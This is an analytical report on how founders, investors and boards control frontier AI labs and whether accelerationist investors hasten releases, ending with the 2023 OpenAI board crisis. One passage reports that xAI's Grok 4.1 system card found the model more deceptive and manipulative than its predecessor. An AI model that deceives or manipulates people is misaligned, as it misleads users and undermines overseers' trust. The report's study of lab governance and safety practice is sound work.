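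An impatient investor could sue the directors over how they balance profit against the public benefit. In a listed public benefit corporation, this requires owning at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. About 22,500 Anthropic shares would be enough at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives. But the investor would probably lose. Delaware law protects the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a person of sound judgment could approve. A month's delay to look for dangerous behaviour would easily meet that test. The same rule would make it hard for a safety-minded stockholder to stop a hasty release.

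Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the S-1 to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do that, since buyers want reassurance that it will make money. But its lawyers also want it to disclose anything that might reduce profits, and Anthropic did warn investors that humanity could face catastrophe. A prospectus is therefore poor evidence of how much revenue the founders would give up for safety. It is much better evidence of who could stop them, because Anthropic could face legal claims if it misdescribed the voting rights.

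### OpenAI's foundation and its promises

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models. No founder can outvote everyone else. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, but the foundation's power over the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

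investingLive (2026) still put Microsoft's share at roughly 27% in June 2026. That figure is probably out of date. In its March funding round OpenAI sold about 14% of itself, which would have reduced Microsoft's stake to about 23% unless Microsoft bought enough new shares to keep up. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, held about 11% at the end of 2025. Neither company can use its shares to choose the board.

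To complete its reorganisation, OpenAI made undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. One is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release a model with a known safety problem to protect the IPO would breach this undertaking.

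It is hard to decide when a release is a safety question. Suppose testers have found nothing alarming but want another month. A director who thinks the extra month would be wasted can treat the release date as a business matter, on which directors may weigh profit. The undertaking is therefore much weaker when nobody knows what more testing would find, which is common, than when the danger is already known.

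OpenAI also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit power to make the company reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the reorganisation. He could attend the company's board meetings but was not a director. Anthropic's trust has no comparable power over a single release. The closest equivalent on Anthropic's board is a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

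The foundation was not very separate from the company, though. In October 2025 nearly all its directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, which it was their job to overrule. Formal control has also failed at OpenAI before. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

The undertakings in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general might not last, either. One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to get a reasonable valuation in an IPO. This is speculation, but financial pressure has already helped to change OpenAI's structure. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement to reorganise.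 Neither investor controlled the board, but both had strong bargaining power and, like any investor, wanted a company whose shares were worth owning.

OpenAI's governance is harder to check than Anthropic's. *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company submitted a confidential draft S-1 in June and had not decided when to list. It has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027. Outsiders cannot read the draft, so the statements of the two attorneys general are better evidence of what OpenAI's directors must do.

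### Labs where one or two people hold the votes

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. When SpaceX listed its shares in June, it adopted a structure that gave Musk supervoting shares, Weinberg reported. According to earlier press reports, he held about 79% of SpaceX's votes and about 42% of its equity. Outside shareholders who wanted to speed up or delay the release of the next Grok model would have to persuade Musk.

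Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta while owning less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg. Marc Andreessen, who equates slowing AI with causing deaths in his manifesto, joined Meta's board in 2008 and was still a director after the 2025 annual meeting. He is the clearest example of an accelerationist with a formal position at a company that trains frontier models. But a single director can't order a release, and Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove him.

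A court case shows how Andreessen has used the position. In 2016 Facebook (now Meta) proposed a new class of non-voting shares that would let Zuckerberg give away stock and keep control. Andreessen sat on the special committee that was supposed to negotiate for the other shareholders. Shareholders sued, and the lawsuit uncovered text messages in which he kept Zuckerberg informed of the committee's concerns while it was meeting. The company dropped the plan in 2017.

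The messages show that Andreessen, a director, had private access to Zuckerberg and was helping him stay in control, which would have made Zuckerberg even less dependent on directors and shareholders. They had nothing to do with AI, so they are not evidence that Andreessen has hurried a model's release. They became public only because somebody sued. If Andreessen had sent similar messages about a release date, the charter would not reveal it, and researchers would probably have no record to use.

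Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half its votes, but neither runs the lab. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, leads it. Google DeepMind is therefore "founder-controlled" only in the sense that Page and Brin control Alphabet. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

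Two younger labs took money from Andreessen Horowitz. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The company is private, so it does not have to publish who holds its votes. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led its $2 billion first funding round. Murati reportedly kept a board vote that outweighed those of all the other directors combined, so the venture firm apparently accepted having no formal control there.

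Investors in many industries, not just AI, give up votes when they badly want to own a company's stock. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they have other rights. They supply it with computing power, and they made some of their promised investment conditional. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's money depended partly on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies, so outsiders can't calculate whether a month's delay would cause it to miss one and so give management a reason to hurry.

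Google now has only modest leverage from withholding money. According to Zinner, Anthropic could still draw $20 billion from Google before the IPO, subject to conditions. Google then bought $10 billion of stock, which left $10 billion. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic estimates it kept from the offering and a private sale held alongside it. Withholding the money would matter more later if Anthropic had spent most of that cash on its $70.7 billion of commitments for the year.

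Broadcom, the chipmaker, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate adds $400 million a year before compounding. Zinner points out that the existence of suppliers' rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

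These contracts are much better suited to imposing return pressure than ideology. A revenue target has the same effect on a release date whether or not the people who set it admire Andreessen. To make funding depend on an accelerationist demand, an investor would need to include a release deadline for the model itself, preferably one that applied even if waiting would earn more. No such clause is publicly known, though the redacted passages might contain one.

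Suppliers may also have motives that fit neither category. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic but also sells its own Gemini models, so it could gain if a Claude release were late. Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and would normally want new versions early. If either company pressed for a particular release date, its own business interests would be the most likely explanation.

Documents rarely record persuasion, so the absence of votes rules out a command but not a treatment effect.

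Founder control makes investor influence hard to detect even where it exists. If Meta releases a model early, Andreessen may have persuaded Zuckerberg, or Zuckerberg may have wanted speed anyway and kept a director who agreed with him. If Anthropic delays a release for a long time, that might show only that its founders worry about AI and set up the company so that nobody could stop them from acting on that worry.

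Founder control also depends on how much investors want a lab's shares. Anthropic's investors paid record sums for stock that left the founders in charge. A weaker lab might have had to offer them board seats, and delays would also strain its finances more. Comparing labs only by who holds the votes could therefore attribute too much of a lab's patience to its founders.

| Lab | Who can choose most of the directors | Can outside investors outvote them? | Main influence left to investors |
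|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the founders and employees together can overrule | No, but Class A holders decide general votes if the founders are deadlocked | Funding conditions, computing supply, persuasion |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No | Future funding, partnership contracts, persuasion |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | No | Persuasion, share price |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No | Persuasion, including by directors such as Andreessen |
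| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | No, if the two vote together | Persuasion, Alphabet's share price |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Future funding, persuasion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not public, but Mira Murati reportedly outvotes the rest of the board | Not in board votes, according to 2025 reports | Future funding, persuasion |

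## Comparisons between labs with different and shared investors

Charters can't show whether an investor persuaded a founder, but persuasion should affect what the lab does. If accelerationist investors make labs hurry, the labs they fund should, on average, do less testing or release sooner than other labs. Checking this requires knowing who has invested in each lab and how the lab behaves.

### Who has invested where

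Andreessen Horowitz has invested in at least five AI labs. According to press reports, it bought OpenAI shares in 2023, and Adekoya (2025), in a review of four venture firms' AI investments, also lists it as an OpenAI investor. It led a funding round at Mistral in December 2023, and Adekoya found one of its venture partners, Anjney Midha, on Mistral's board. xAI named the firm among the investors in its $6 billion round of May 2024. Later that year, the firm joined Sequoia Capital and others in investing $1 billion in Safe Superintelligence. It then led Thinking Machines Lab's first round in 2025.

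These announcements name investors but rarely give the size of each stake. Andreessen Horowitz might own 5% of one lab and 0.1% of another, and a simple list of investors would treat the two alike. SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, so the firm's xAI stake should now be a small stake in the combined rocket and AI company, unless the firm has sold it.

Founders Fund has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Press reports named it as a buyer of OpenAI shares in 2023, and Anthropic listed it as a co-leader of a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. It was also an early investor in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

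Labs often share investors. Journalists covering Anthropic's February round counted at least a dozen investors with money in both Anthropic and OpenAI, including Sequoia. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reported that Microsoft had committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia $10 billion, and both companies also own part of OpenAI. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, agreed in early 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

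An investor with equal stakes in two labs gains little if one takes customers from the other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such an investor would have an enmity close to zero between the two, and so less reason to want either lab to cut its testing. But stakes are seldom equal, and an investor in both labs would still want them to stay ahead of Google.

### Grades for safety practices

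The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of company conduct. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026. They sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score in which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

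Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C. Meta received a D+ (1.32), and xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, scored between 0.47 and 0.88.

A low score can mean that a company behaves badly or that it discloses very little. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, and it can't check most of what companies report. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. But a lack of disclosure doesn't fully explain xAI's result. The experts failed it on current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others, including minors.

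The index is awkward for testing the influence of investors because one of its indicators is legal structure, and companies score higher if they have a public benefit mandate or a body that can resist shareholders. A researcher who used the overall score to test whether shareholder power makes labs less safe would therefore be assuming part of the answer. In practice this has little effect on the ranking. If we drop the governance area and average the published letter grades for the other five areas, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral stay in the same order.

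The other difficulty is that some indicators concern opinions. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. They also get credit if their leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk. A company with an accelerationist founder would lose points on these indicators even if it tested every model for a year.

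### Promises kept

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to do safety research and to have people attack their models before release to find weaknesses. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found patchy compliance a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring rubric for the eight commitments and applied it to what the companies had publicly disclosed. In the published version of the study, which covers 16 companies, OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%.

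Andreessen Horowitz invested in OpenAI, which still kept its promises better, on this measure, than companies without the firm's money. But xAI and Mistral never signed the White House commitments, so the study leaves out the two labs with the worst grades among those the firm backs. Companies that choose to make safety promises probably differ from those that don't, and a study of signatories can't show whether an investor talked a lab out of signing.

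### Late safety reports

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a report, called a system card or model card, on what the model can do and how the lab tested it. The time between the release and the report is an appealing measure because anyone can calculate it from two dates.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Researchers at rival labs criticised the omission in the meantime. Google had also been late that spring, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a model card. Google DeepMind has no venture investors, so a late report doesn't require an accelerationist shareholder.

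xAI has since become more punctual. The card for Grok 4.1 carries the date 17 November 2025, the day the model came out. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a report before or at the same time as they deploy a new frontier model. If companies obey, the gap falls to zero everywhere and no longer measures anyone's willingness to wait.

Researchers can still compare what the reports contain. Grok 4.1's card reports no risk level for the model and no tests of whether it could automate AI research. For hacking ability, it relies on two standard benchmarks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, describes five sets of hacking tests, including simulated company networks and evaluations by outside organisations. Grok 4.1's card also reports that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor. xAI's decision to release it anyway is worrying,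 but the card doesn't record who wanted the release.

### Outside testing

Some labs let independent organisations test a model before its release. According to the Future of Life Institute, five organisations tested GPT-5.5, including the British and American government institutes. Three firms tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.7, and Meta named eight firms that tested Muse Spark or helped design and interpret the tests. xAI named nobody for Grok 4.1, and there is no public record of such testing at Mistral.

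Meta used eight outside testing firms, more than Anthropic, but the number of firms doesn't measure the quality of the testing. One of the eight is Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. The timing of the tests also matters. Meta told the institute that outside testers finished before most of its staff began using the model, while at OpenAI they finished afterwards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also disclosed how long their testers had, and in both cases the longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. This is one of the few published numbers that bear on release timing, since no lab routinely announces when it finished a model. It is only a rough guide because internal testing can begin earlier and go on longer.

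### Research and spending

The institute also counted papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, starting from a list by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Between 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta 9. xAI and Mistral published none.

Paper counts are a poor measure of how much a lab spends on safety. One paper may take two people a month and another thirty people a year, and a lab can keep its best safety work secret. The counts also aren't adjusted for lab size. Anthropic was much smaller than Google DeepMind for most of this period, so its 46 papers probably reflect a larger share of its effort.

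In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition that includes reliability and bias. They found 1,178 papers from five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified them with the help of an OpenAI model. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. Company research concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Only 4% of it dealt with high-stakes problems that appear once people use the models, in areas such as misinformation and medical advice.

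Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives steer companies away from findings that could hurt sales. Their comparison gives this limited support, because the share at universities was similarly low, at 6%, and universities have no AI products to protect. They also point out that academics can't get the data needed to study these problems. Companies have that data, so the low percentages could have different causes. The study doesn't include xAI or Mistral, and it can't distinguish the influence of one company's investors from another's.

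Few direct figures for safety spending exist. The institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety. Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes.

Companies publish more about what they give to outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about 0.02% of the $34 billion it spent in 2025, to a fund for independent research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Google DeepMind's safety fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Such grants could add to a large internal effort or be a cheap substitute for one.

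Even a published budget would need interpretation, because return pressure alone would lead a lab to fund much of the safety work that customers value, as in Tsoy's model. Spending on dangers that customers don't notice would be more revealing, but no lab publishes that figure.

### Ownership and conduct side by side

The table covers the labs with known links to Andreessen Horowitz or Founders Fund.

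| Lab | Founded; owner | Link to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) or Founders Fund | Index score | Outside organisations named for the graded model | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021; independent | Founders Fund | 2.66 (C+) | 1 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2015; independent | Both | 2.28 (C) | 5 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010; Alphabet | Founders Fund, before 2014 | 2.01 (C) | 3 | 40 |
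| Meta | 2013 (its AI lab); Meta | Marc Andreessen as a director | 1.32 (D+) | 8 | 9 |
| xAI | 2023; SpaceX | a16z, and Founders Fund through SpaceX | 0.65 (F) | None | 0 |
| Mistral | 2023; independent | a16z | 0.33 (F) | None | 0 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024; independent | a16z | No grade | No data | No data |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025; independent | a16z | No grade | No data | No data |

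The labs Andreessen Horowitz has invested in score worse on average. OpenAI, xAI and Mistral average 1.09, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta average 2.00, a difference of 0.91, or almost a full letter grade.

With so few labs, chance could easily produce a gap this large. There are 20 ways to divide six labs into two groups of three, and in three of them the first group trails the second by at least 0.91. Three labs labeled accelerationist at random would therefore have a 15% chance of trailing the others by that much.

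The result also depends largely on who counts as an accelerationist investor. If Marc Andreessen's seat on Meta's board counts, Meta moves to the other group and the gap grows to 1.19. If the current stakes of Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's firm, count but the board seat doesn't, Anthropic moves instead and the gap shrinks to less than 0.2. A researcher could defend including Founders Fund because Thiel believes society takes too few risks, or excluding it because he has modest expectations of AI. Counting every past and present link would leave no graded lab in the table for comparison.

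Adding the three Chinese companies to the labs without Andreessen Horowitz's money reduces the original gap to 0.28. These companies have low scores and no known connection to American accelerationists. They also work under different laws and disclosure customs, so it is debatable whether they belong in the comparison.

### Too many explanations for six labs

Age fits the scores better than investors do. All four graded labs in the table that date from 2021 or earlier outscore both labs founded in 2023, and the gap between the two groups is about 1.6. Older labs have had more time to hire safety researchers, write policies, build relationships with outside testers and publish papers. Age can't fully explain xAI's lack of papers, though, since Anthropic published 7 in 2023, when it was two years old.

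The founders' views also fit the scores well. The people who started DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worried about advanced AI from the beginning, and those labs have the three highest scores. According to the institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks and sometimes dismiss them. Musk fits the pattern less well, because he has warned about AI for more than a decade but controls a lab with a failing grade. How a founder runs companies may predict a lab's score better than the founder's stated fears do.

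How a lab makes money could also affect its release and safety decisions. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may ask about safety before they buy. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can afford to treat AI as a long-term investment. Mistral has far less money than its American rivals, so a large safety team would take up a greater share of its budget.

A parent company might give a lab money and lawyers, or it might impose its own priorities. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all belong to larger companies, and their scores range from 2.01 down to 0.65, so having a parent doesn't predict much by itself. The identity of the parent may matter, but these labs all have different parents, so each would be its own category.

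That makes at least five possible explanations: investors, age, founders, business model and parent company. A standard statistical model with five explanations has six adjustable numbers, one for each explanation and one for the starting level. Unless some of the explanations duplicate each other, the model can fit six labs' scores exactly, even if the explanations are irrelevant, such as the chief executive's height. A seventh lab would leave only one piece of information for testing the model.

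The institute has published four editions of the index, but its four grades for OpenAI aren't independent observations, because the company's founders, age and investors are nearly the same each time.

A comparison between labs could also miss an effect of investors' beliefs, because labs copy and fear each other. Suppose accelerationist investors persuaded xAI to release models sooner, and Anthropic then shortened its tests to keep up. Both labs would have changed because of the investors, but the difference between them might be as small as before.

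Changes to the labs' pledges to pause show how such pressure could spread. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI now make some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. Google first wrote that it "would" put further work on hold, then that it might, and now makes no such commitment. Four labs with very different owners moved in the same direction, which suggests a common cause such as competition. We can't tell from this comparison whether accelerationist money contributed to that competition.

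### One investor, several labs

Comparing labs that share an investor holds the investor's beliefs roughly constant. If those beliefs decided how a lab behaves, the labs Andreessen Horowitz has invested in should behave similarly. But their scores run from 0.33 for Mistral to 2.28 for OpenAI, a range of 1.95, compared with 2.33 for all six graded labs in the table. Knowing that the firm has invested in a lab therefore narrows down the lab's score very little.

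The same is true of investors without a manifesto. Lightspeed, another venture firm, has backed the labs with the highest and lowest scores in the index. It led Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and a $3.5 billion round at Anthropic in 2025.

The sharpest contrast is between Safe Superintelligence and xAI. Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders said that selling nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Safe Superintelligence a few months after investing in xAI, which was releasing new versions of Grok as quickly as it could. The two investments suggest that the firm's beliefs do not always lead it to demand early release.

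Safe Superintelligence's policy has since become less strict. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company might change its plan if superintelligence took a long time to build. He also saw more value than before in letting the public experience powerful AI, and expected any release to be gradual. He still saw advantages in staying out of the commercial race. The company publishes little about its plans and may have changed them further in the past year.

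An accelerationist could also have reasons to make this investment. The founders promised to improve their AI's abilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead. An accelerationist might think that a small team with no customers would reach superintelligence sooner than a company that also has to run chatbots. Such an investor wants fast development and may not care about early releases. Alternatively, the firm may simply have wanted a share in whatever Sutskever did next, since venture firms expect most of their investments to fail and a few to cover the losses.

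So Andreessen Horowitz's beliefs alone don't determine a lab's release policy. They could still affect some labs, because an investor can press one company and not another. The firm knew Safe Superintelligence's plan before it invested and may have agreed not to interfere, but it might have urged OpenAI or Mistral to hurry. The average effect across its portfolio could then be close to zero even if the effect at one lab was large.

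This reply is reasonable, but it can explain away any result unless someone specifies in advance which labs the investor would press. The obvious guess is that it would press the labs where it has the most access. Andreessen Horowitz led a large round at Mistral and had a partner on the board, whereas it is one of many investors at OpenAI, and Musk has voting control at xAI. Mistral has the lowest score of the three, which fits this guess, but it had a one-in-three chance of coming last by chance alone.

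Mistral was releasing models quickly and with few safeguards before Andreessen Horowitz invested, which suggests a selection effect. The company released its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link, and critics soon found that the model would answer dangerous questions. Andreessen Horowitz led Mistral's investment round in December. The venture firm may have invested because it approved of Mistral's approach, but it could still have discouraged the company from becoming more cautious as it grew.

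The timing at xAI is more suggestive. Musk's company registered as a benefit corporation in April 2023, with the stated purpose of benefiting society and the environment. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, the same month it announced its $6 billion round. New investors might have asked for the change, although Musk could have wanted it himself. Even if investors did ask, Andreessen Horowitz was only one of them. Sequoia, the fund manager Fidelity and a Saudi holding company also invested, and any of these investors could have preferred a company with a duty only to its shareholders.

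## Case reports: when investors pressed a lab

Nobody outside xAI knows whether an investor asked the company to give up its benefit status. In a few other cases, journalists and lawyers have learned which investors pressed a lab and roughly what they said. Each case raises four questions: who pressed, what reason they gave, whether an investor interested only in returns would have done the same, and whether the lab changed course.

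### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted to dismiss him were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology executive. According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) report on his later testimony, Sutskever had written a report for the other three in which he accused Altman of habitual lying and of making OpenAI a bad place to develop safe AI. The directors' public statement did not mention the release of any particular model.

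Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents about the two companies, found that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of Altman's dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary where Altman and his colleagues could work. Microsoft was also working with the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global to get him reinstated, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI board pressed by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman*.

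The board resisted the pressure and on Sunday appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

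### What the investors stood to lose

The investors had a financial reason to want Altman back. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that venture firms feared their stakes would become worthless if he and the staff moved to Microsoft. Most of these firms had invested that April at a valuation of $29 billion. They had a claim on future profits but no control over the company, and some were considering a lawsuit against the directors.

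Joshua Kushner's venture firm, Thrive, was also about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares from employees at a valuation of $86 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Thrive had not yet wired the money and was proceeding on the assumption that Altman would return. After he did, Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported that the sale would go ahead. The Thrive-led group planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more.

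When the crisis began, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called Kushner before anyone else. Lightcap expected a panicked investor, but Kushner asked how he could help, and the two spoke around the clock for the next five days, according to *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023). Lightcap gave this account for a flattering magazine profile, but it is believable, because everyone at OpenAI already knew that the share sale depended on Thrive, so Kushner didn't need to threaten anyone.

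Microsoft's stake was much larger. GeekWire reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment. Nadella later testified that he wanted to stop OpenAI's people from starting a new company or joining a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. An investor with no opinion about how fast AI should develop would have had good reason to do the same.

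### Vinod Khosla's argument

Khosla Ventures also wanted Altman back, and its founder, Vinod Khosla, gave a non-financial reason. Just after that weekend, he published an opinion piece in The Information that blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Khosla wrote that by misapplying these ideas, the directors could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Like Andreessen in his manifesto, he treats delay as a harm to the people who would have benefited.

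Khosla also had a lot of money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'He wanted to be CEO'* that the firm first invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, for about 5% of the company. At a valuation of $86 billion, 5% would be worth $4.3 billion, although later funding rounds must have diluted the stake and OpenAI then capped investors' profits.

Khosla, Thrive, Tiger Global and Microsoft all asked for Altman's reinstatement at the same time. The other three could want this without a theory about effective altruism. Khosla may have believed everything in his article, but his financial interest was enough to explain his request. Andreessen Horowitz, the most outspoken accelerationist firm, also owned OpenAI shares, but Bloomberg's reports on the campaign named the other four investors and not Andreessen Horowitz.

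Belief probably mattered more in Khosla's original decision to invest. He told Fortune in 2026 that he had wanted a second strong AI effort in the West because he feared Chinese dominance. He put in twice as much as in any first investment he had made in 40 years, and sent his own investors a letter apologising for how foolhardy it looked. An investor who apologises for a deal may well have had a motive besides profit. But Khosla described his motives years later, when the investment had made him look brilliant. Even if belief led him to fund OpenAI, that is a selection effect and doesn't show that he changed how the lab behaved.

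### Why the board gave way

Scientific American's opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the outcome a "resounding victory" for accelerationists and blamed very rich people who disliked the board's decision. Accelerationists did like the result, but that is poor evidence that they caused it. Investors pressed the board all weekend, and the board responded by hiring a different chief executive. It gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

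OpenAI's staff were angry before Microsoft publicly offered them jobs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of OpenAI employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. But many of them might have reconsidered without other jobs to go to. In their letter, the staff said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, or an average of $32 million per employee, including matching their pay and the OpenAI equity they had yet to receive.

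Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in 2026 that the offer made the employees' threats much more credible. She said it "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would keep building powerful AI without a nonprofit overseeing them. A director who cared only about safety could have concluded that keeping OpenAI together under Altman was the lesser evil.

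Sutskever similarly testified that he reversed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom the board first chose as interim chief executive, testified that Altman set executives against one another. She had still wanted him back because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

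Signing the letter did not necessarily show loyalty to Altman, either. If employees had sold all of the $1 billion of stock in the planned purchase, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each, though surely in very unequal amounts. An employee might have signed because they admired Altman, because they were counting on the money for a house, or because they had doubts about him but did not want to be one of the 23 who refused.

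The threat of a mass departure therefore looks like the immediate cause, and Microsoft's money made the threat believable. Loyalty and the employees' own finances both contributed, though nobody can determine how much each did. Accelerationist belief is the least necessary part of the explanation, because the directors would have faced the same letter on Monday night even if Khosla had not voiced his opinions.

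### What changed at OpenAI afterwards

The reversal reinstated a chief executive. It affected release timing and safety investment indirectly, mainly through the new board.

On 21 November, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors by text message. GeekWire reported that in a version of the thread made public in 2026, Nadella rejected Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When a lawyer asked why he had suggested nobody with a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem and that he thought the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

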